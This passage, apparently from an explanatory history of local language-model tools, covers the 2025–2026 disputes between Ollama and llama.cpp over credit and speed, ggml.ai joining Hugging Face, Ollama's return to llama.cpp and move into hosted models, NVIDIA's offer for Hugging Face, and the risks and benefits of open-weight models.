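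Ollama answered that it had checked its results against OpenAI's own implementation, and it pointed to a speed test by an outside user. Only the speed test addressed Gerganov's complaint, which was about speed, and he doubted the test. Its graph showed Ollama generating text faster as the context (the text the model has to take into account) grew longer, and processing 16,000 tokens in less total time than 8,000. A longer context should mean more work for each new token. Gerganov asked whether Ollama was limiting the context to 8,000 tokens. If it was, the 16,000-token run would have handled only half its text, making it about the same size as the 8,000-token run. The quoted exchange ends without an answer.

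Separate development also produced incompatible files. One user found that llama.cpp could not load the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model that Ollama had downloaded, though other models from Ollama had worked. Sleeping Robots reports the reverse problem, with Ollama lacking support for tensor types used in other copies of the model. For a while, a GGUF file of gpt-oss that worked in one program might not work in another, a problem GGUF was meant to end. One defender replied that Ollama had changed ggml to support the model on release day and would have to make its code compatible again. The defender added that compatibility problems with new models often lasted longer than this.

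### How much slower was Ollama?

Sleeping Robots puts llama.cpp at 161 tokens a second and Ollama at 89 on the same hardware and model, which makes llama.cpp 1.8 times as fast. It attributes the figures to "multiple community tests" but does not name the tests, the model, the graphics card, the software versions or the settings. It also mentions gaps of 30–50% on a CPU and about 70% with a Qwen coding model, again with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, so all of these figures are best treated as informal results.

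Such a gap could come from a setting rather than a slower engine. In the earlier example, where the graphics card's memory is eight times as fast as ordinary memory, putting a share x of the weights in ordinary memory multiplies the time per token by

(1 − x) + 8x = 1 + 7x.

A 1.8-fold slowdown then requires x to be only about 0.12, or roughly four layers of a 32-layer model. If Ollama left slightly more of the card's memory unused than llama.cpp did, that alone could account for the difference. Sleeping Robots lists poor division of models between the card and ordinary memory as one cause, along with Ollama's server program and its outdated copy of the engine.

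In the Hacker News discussion of April 2026, several users said they had switched to llama.cpp and found it faster or lighter on memory, while one remembered it as much slower than Ollama. To separate the effect of the engine from that of the default settings, a test would have to use the same GGUF file, context length and number of layers on the GPU, and report the version of each program. Without such a test, the figures suggest that Ollama was often slower with its default settings, but not by how much. Newcomers who never change the settings are affected equally whether the defaults or the engine cause the slowness.

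### The April 2026 essay and the replies

*Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama* combined these complaints with the ones about model names, templates and storage into a single accusation. It said that Ollama's founders put a simple interface on somebody else's engine and hid how much they depended on it so that investors would value the company more highly. According to the essay, they then made it hard for users to leave and added parts that could earn money.

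The essay's best new example is the desktop app that Ollama released in July 2025. Ollama developed the app in a private repository and shipped it without a licence, but its website put the download button next to a link to the open-source project, so people could easily think the app was open source too. The developers did not answer complaints for months, then published the app's code in the main repository that November.

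The essay is less convincing as evidence of a plan. Its account of the founders' motives rests on the order of events, with no statement from an investor or employee. Ollama's hashed files, for instance, have a practical use besides making it harder for users to leave. The essay also describes a security flaw that could let a hostile registry obtain a user's login token, which is a good reason to distrust the software but is unrelated to credit.

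NobodyWho's developers, whose library for running models inside other apps is also built on llama.cpp, sided with the essay the same month. Their *Notes on "Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama"* says they credit llama.cpp at the top of their README, use ordinary GGUF files and have contributed more than 30 changes to the projects they depend on. They had an obvious interest in the comparison. Most of those changes went to a library that connects llama.cpp to the Rust language, and only a handful went to llama.cpp itself.

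Ollama's defenders on Hacker News mostly talked about convenience. One command downloaded a suitable model and ran it, sometimes on an AMD graphics card that the user had expected to configure. Several people had avoided llama.cpp because its name made them think it was a library for C++ programmers. llama.cpp had since added a web chat page, a one-line download command and model switching, so the difference was smaller by 2026 but had not disappeared. One reader who tried llama.cpp after reading the essay got an error with Google's Gemma 4 because the installed version was too old to support the model's architecture, and fixed it by updating.

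The defenders also had a good point that Gerganov could have picked a licence with stricter terms for companies. One commenter said that, as far as they knew, Gerganov had complained about missing attribution and not about commercial use. A company has to earn money to pay its staff, and Ollama's main program remained free and open source throughout.

There is a strong case that Ollama had the right to build a business on llama.cpp and that what it added was valuable, but neither point explains why it played down llama.cpp's role. When one commenter compared Ollama and llama.cpp to the Linux distributions Ubuntu and Debian, another replied that Ubuntu openly calls Debian "the rock on which Ubuntu is built". Ollama could have written something similar without making its tool less convenient, as it had in its first README.

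### Kawrakow's complaint against llama.cpp

llama.cpp's maintainers faced a complaint about credit too. Iwan Kawrakow designed many of llama.cpp's quantization types, including the family to which the popular Q4_K_M belongs. Kawrakow now runs a fork called ik_llama.cpp, which has newer types, and says that llama.cpp's developers have reused code and ideas from this work without acknowledgement.

The MIT licence requires a developer who copies a substantial piece of Kawrakow's code to keep the notice that came with it. Copyright does not protect the idea behind a quantization method, so a developer who studies the method and writes new code for it does not have to keep the notice, even if most programmers would think it fair to credit the source. Kawrakow's complaint covers both code and ideas, but only the part about code could be a breach of the licence.

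In the maintainers' favour, llama.cpp uses a shared notice for everyone who contributes. Debian's copyright records, for example, attribute code from the project to "The ggml authors", the same line that Ollama's critics wanted in its downloads. The shared notice saves the maintainers from listing hundreds of people in every copy, and the project's change history still records who submitted what. This works well for code that Kawrakow gave to llama.cpp directly, but when somebody else brings code over from the fork, the history shows that person as the submitter, and Kawrakow's name survives only if they include it.

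In February 2026 a contributor opened a pull request to add some of Kawrakow's newer quantization types to llama.cpp with attribution. Kawrakow accepted the arrangement, but Gerganov closed the request. A maintainer does not have to take code just because its author consents to the licence terms, and there can be practical reasons to refuse. Each new type needs routines for many kinds of processor and graphics card, and once people have made files with it, the developers have to support those files for years. Such reasons would justify rejecting the new types but would not answer the complaint about earlier borrowing. Because the request was closed, hobbyists who wanted to use these types still had to install the fork.

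## Hugging Face, Ollama's return to llama.cpp and the turn to the cloud, 2026

On 20 February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026), Gerganov's team would still spend all its time on llama.cpp, with "full autonomy and leadership on the technical directions and the community". The project would remain "100% open-source", and Hugging Face would supply "long-term sustainable resources".

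The announcement doesn't state a price, a budget or how long the funding will last. It doesn't name a licence either, but the code that Gerganov and others have already published is under the MIT licence, so anyone who dislikes a later change can fork an earlier version. A fork would lack the paid developers, now taken on by Hugging Face, who review changes and fix faults. Most comments under the announcement were congratulations. One reader listed older open-source projects that the reader thought had declined after companies took them over, and another joked that llama.cpp would one day require a Hugging Face login to quantize a model.

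The technical plan was to make moving a new model from transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, to llama.cpp almost a "single-click" job. Transformers contains the definitions of many model architectures, and llama.cpp's developers normally have to write their own version of each one. An early result went in the other direction. In September, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) announced that Python programmers could now load a GGUF file in transformers and run it there. This is useful to them but doesn't by itself spare llama.cpp's developers any work on new architectures.

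Hugging Face also promised to make the software easier for "casual users". Willison pointed out that llama.cpp's developers had largely left this job to Ollama and LM Studio, and mentioned LlamaBarn, the team's own app for the Mac menu bar. In late May the developers opened llama.app, an official site with a one-line installer and a single `llama` command, which gave llama.cpp much of the convenience that had drawn people to Ollama. Typing `llama serve` starts a server, and a coding agent called Pi can then find the local model without configuration. The site advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits" and has a page of suggested models.

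### Ollama 0.30

Ollama was by then preparing to drop the ggml-based engine it had announced a year earlier. *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (PenguinPulse, 2026) quotes the note for a test version from May, which describes a change to "directly support llama.cpp instead of building on top of GGML". The finished version 0.30, which Ollama announced on 5 June, runs GGUF models through llama.cpp and uses a separate engine, based on Apple's MLX library, to run models on Apple chips.

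The announcement ends by acknowledging the work of Georgi Gerganov and the llama.cpp maintainers, along with engineers at NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Intel. Critics had been asking for this kind of credit since 2024. The acknowledgement appears in a blog post rather than in a notice in the downloaded program, so it does not settle the licence complaint.

Ollama listed several practical gains. More models worked without special preparation, including fine-tuned models from Unsloth, a company whose GGUF files are popular with hobbyists. Ollama also turned on Vulkan by default. Vulkan is a standard way for programs to use graphics hardware from different makers, so more people could use AMD or Intel hardware without installing extra libraries.

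Ollama reported a speed-up of up to 20% on NVIDIA hardware, based on a test of Gemma 4 26B, quantized as Q4_K_M, on an RTX 5090. A model of that size takes roughly 16 GB at this quantization, so all the weights fit in the card's 32 GB. The test therefore doesn't cover models that Ollama has to split between the card and system memory, where a poor split can reduce speed by far more than 20%. It also compares Ollama with its own earlier performance, so it doesn't show how close Ollama now comes to llama.cpp used directly.

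*Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken* (2026), a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes one user's problems after the change. The user was running Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model with about 124 billion weights, on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer for AI. With the new versions of Ollama, answers broke off partway through. Lowering the temperature made the failures rarer but did not stop them. After the user went back to version 0.24.0, all 20 test requests that involved several tools worked.

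The user suspected a connection with an older thread, *Nemotron-3-Super 120B on GB10*, where someone had found that Ollama's file for this model would not load in llama.cpp. Ollama had packed the experts' weights differently, so one dimension of a tensor was 1,024 where llama.cpp expected 4,096. But a wrong shape should stop a model from loading, and here the model loaded and then failed partway through an answer. The user's own diagnosis seems more likely: a fault in the parser, the code that picks out tool requests and other structure from the model's output. It is unclear whether the faulty parser belonged to Ollama or llama.cpp.

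This is one report about one model on unusual hardware, but Ollama's staff had reportedly given this kind of failure as their reason for leaving llama.cpp. The user's remedy was to stay on a version known to work. Critics had recommended the same to Ollama, and it has the same drawback with newer models.

The older thread also contains a more detailed speed comparison than most. llama.cpp generated 14.4 tokens a second and Ollama 14.2, practically no difference. However, the two programs used different files, of 66 GB and 86 GB, so the test did not compare the engines alone.

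Ollama kept writing model code after June. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own notes, shows its developers regularly updating llama.cpp and working heavily on the MLX engine. Some models now run on the MLX engine first. Inkling 2 Mini, a model with 26 billion weights, ran only on Apple's chips when Ollama added it on 21 November, and owners of other computers had to wait for a later release.

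### Investors and hosted models

In July, five weeks after the return to llama.cpp, Ollama raised $65 million in a funding round led by the investment firm Theory Ventures. Dina (2026), in *Ollama raises $65M for its open-model AI platform*, puts its total funding at $88 million, including this round. Ollama said it was "serving 8.9 million developers", which could include anyone from people who run agents all day to people who tried a model once.

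People who use Ollama's free program to run free models on their own computers pay the company nothing. Hosted models give it something to charge for, and they give users access to the best open-weight models, which are now too large for home computers. Mistral Large 4, for instance, has 1.05 trillion weights, which would take about 590 GB at 4.5 bits each, even though only 52 billion are active for any one token.

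Ollama's *Cloud models* listed 17 hosted models in October 2026, out of 245 in its library. These are some of the prices:

| Hosted model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.68 | $2.09 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 |

A single question costs a small fraction of a cent with the cheapest of these. Coding agents cost much more, because the model keeps no memory between requests and the agent has to send the whole conversation again at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps, sending 40,000 tokens and receiving 2,000 each time, sends 2 million tokens in total and receives 100,000. At the listed prices that costs $7.50 with Kimi K3 and 35 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, though a discount for repeated text could reduce both.

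LM Studio offers hosted models too, along with an AI agent called Bionic.

When a user chooses a hosted model, Ollama's server sends the request over the internet to the company's service instead of answering it on the user's computer, even when the window or command looks the same. The request contains the new question, the earlier conversation and any images or document passages that the user or a tool has added. A coding agent also sends the contents of files it has opened and the output of commands it has run. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the service normally has to decrypt it to run the model. Files that nobody has attached and no agent has read stay on the user's computer.

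In its funding post, Ollama wrote that users who needed more computing power could "carry that same trust into the cloud". But a cloud customer depends on the company's promises about what it stores and who can read it, whereas a person with a local model can unplug the network cable and see that it still works.

The same post said that with open models readers were "never locked out of the models your agent or app depends on". By November Ollama had added a message for people who tried to start a cloud model it had retired. Because the weights are public, those people could look for another host or, with enough memory, run the model themselves. They were better off than customers of a closed model, but few of them could run a trillion-weight model themselves.

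### NVIDIA's offer for Hugging Face

llama.cpp's new home soon had a prospective owner. On 3 September NVIDIA's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to models from every maker and that nobody would need NVIDIA hardware to build on it or deploy through it. According to Huang, Hugging Face's own chief executive had proposed the sale.

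The announcement matters to llama.cpp because the program is one of the main ways to run models on non-NVIDIA hardware. Gerganov welcomed the deal on X, saying that NVIDIA's engineers had contributed code and lent hardware for more than a year. He also called hardware independence one of the project's most important qualities and said that support for all kinds of hardware would continue as before.

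llama.cpp is unlikely to suddenly drop support for AMD or Apple chips, since the change would be obvious and would probably provoke a fork. A gradual shift toward NVIDIA would be harder to notice. NVIDIA could pay for more work on its own cards than anyone pays for on other hardware, and llama.cpp would slowly come to run best on them without anybody breaking a promise. That may already happen to some extent in any project where hardware companies contribute code for their own products. The best protection is for AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and volunteers to keep contributing too.

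Hugging Face also distributes most of the files that these tools run. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, reports that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The report came from two unnamed people, and the department declined to comment. NVIDIA expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so in December 2026 it did not yet own Hugging Face.

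### llama.cpp gets version numbers

For more than three years, llama.cpp's developers identified their frequent releases by build number. Ollama's notes from 10 November, for example, record an update to build b12257. Three days later, *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) announced the first numbered version under the heading "A stronger foundation for the local AI ecosystem".

Version 1.1.0 followed on 26 November. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026), an article on a Japanese local-model news site, lists support for several audio models and a change to the way other programs pass tokens to the engine. The developers deprecated the old method, which means it still works but programmers should stop using it. Toolmakers therefore get some warning before they have to change their code, whereas owners of model files seldom got any in 2023.

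The release also added automatic quantization to a target number of bits per weight. Until then, people usually picked a ready-made recipe such as Q4_K_M and checked whether the result fitted. With a target, they can start from the memory they have:

bits per weight = memory for weights in GB × 8 / billions of weights

A 24 GB card with 4 GB kept free for the conversation has 20 GB for the weights. A model with 35 billion weights can then have 20 × 8 / 35, or about 4.6, bits per weight. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) reports that the next version, on 4 December, added support for Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model of this size.

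### Open models and their risks

In February Hugging Face described its shared goal with Gerganov's team as making "open-source superintelligence accessible to the world". The announcement does not define superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human, or discuss what people might do with it or whether they could control it. Gerganov and the toolmakers have said little publicly about AI risk or regulation, and mostly talk about speed, privacy and ownership. The r/LocalLLaMA members quoted by Lee and colleagues had similar concerns, and worried more about companies changing or restricting models than about what the models might do.

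Huang went a little further in the September announcement, arguing that open models spread leadership in AI across many institutions and help AI "advance safely". NVIDIA has a commercial reason to argue this, because it sells the chips that many of these models run on.

The most serious objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a dangerous fault for every user at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the maker can do none of this. It can publish a safer version, but the old files still work, and anyone with modest resources can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests. When a program sends no usage data, as many hobbyists prefer, no company can notice that somebody is using it to plan a crime.

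In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a study of Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Censys's scans found about 175,000 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half advertised tool calling, which might let a stranger do more than generate text. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the same computer, so in most cases somebody had presumably changed that setting, perhaps to use the model from another device. The number of servers running at any one time was probably lower than the total, because home internet addresses change and many servers appeared only briefly. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity.

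The default is already safe, so changing it cannot prevent this, but requiring a password would help. The owners are also at risk, because strangers can use their electricity and hardware, and the traffic appears to come from the owners' address.

Defenders of open weights can answer that if every capable model ran only on company servers, a few firms could read what people ask, decide which questions to answer, and change or withdraw a model that others depend on. The therapist on r/LocalLLaMA needed patients' information to stay on the machine, and no hosted service could fully meet that need. Researchers can also examine and alter a downloaded model in ways that a company does not have to allow.

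The balance between these arguments depends largely on what the models can do. The 2023 models that became incoherent after a few dozen tokens gave criminals very little, so the benefit to privacy clearly outweighed the risk. Promotional text in Ollama's library now describes GLM-5.3-Flash as approaching Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's closed models, on coding and agent tests. Skill at writing software is also useful for attacking it. The benefits of privacy and independence do not require every model to be downloadable, and a developer who is unsure about a new model can test it on a server first and release the weights later.
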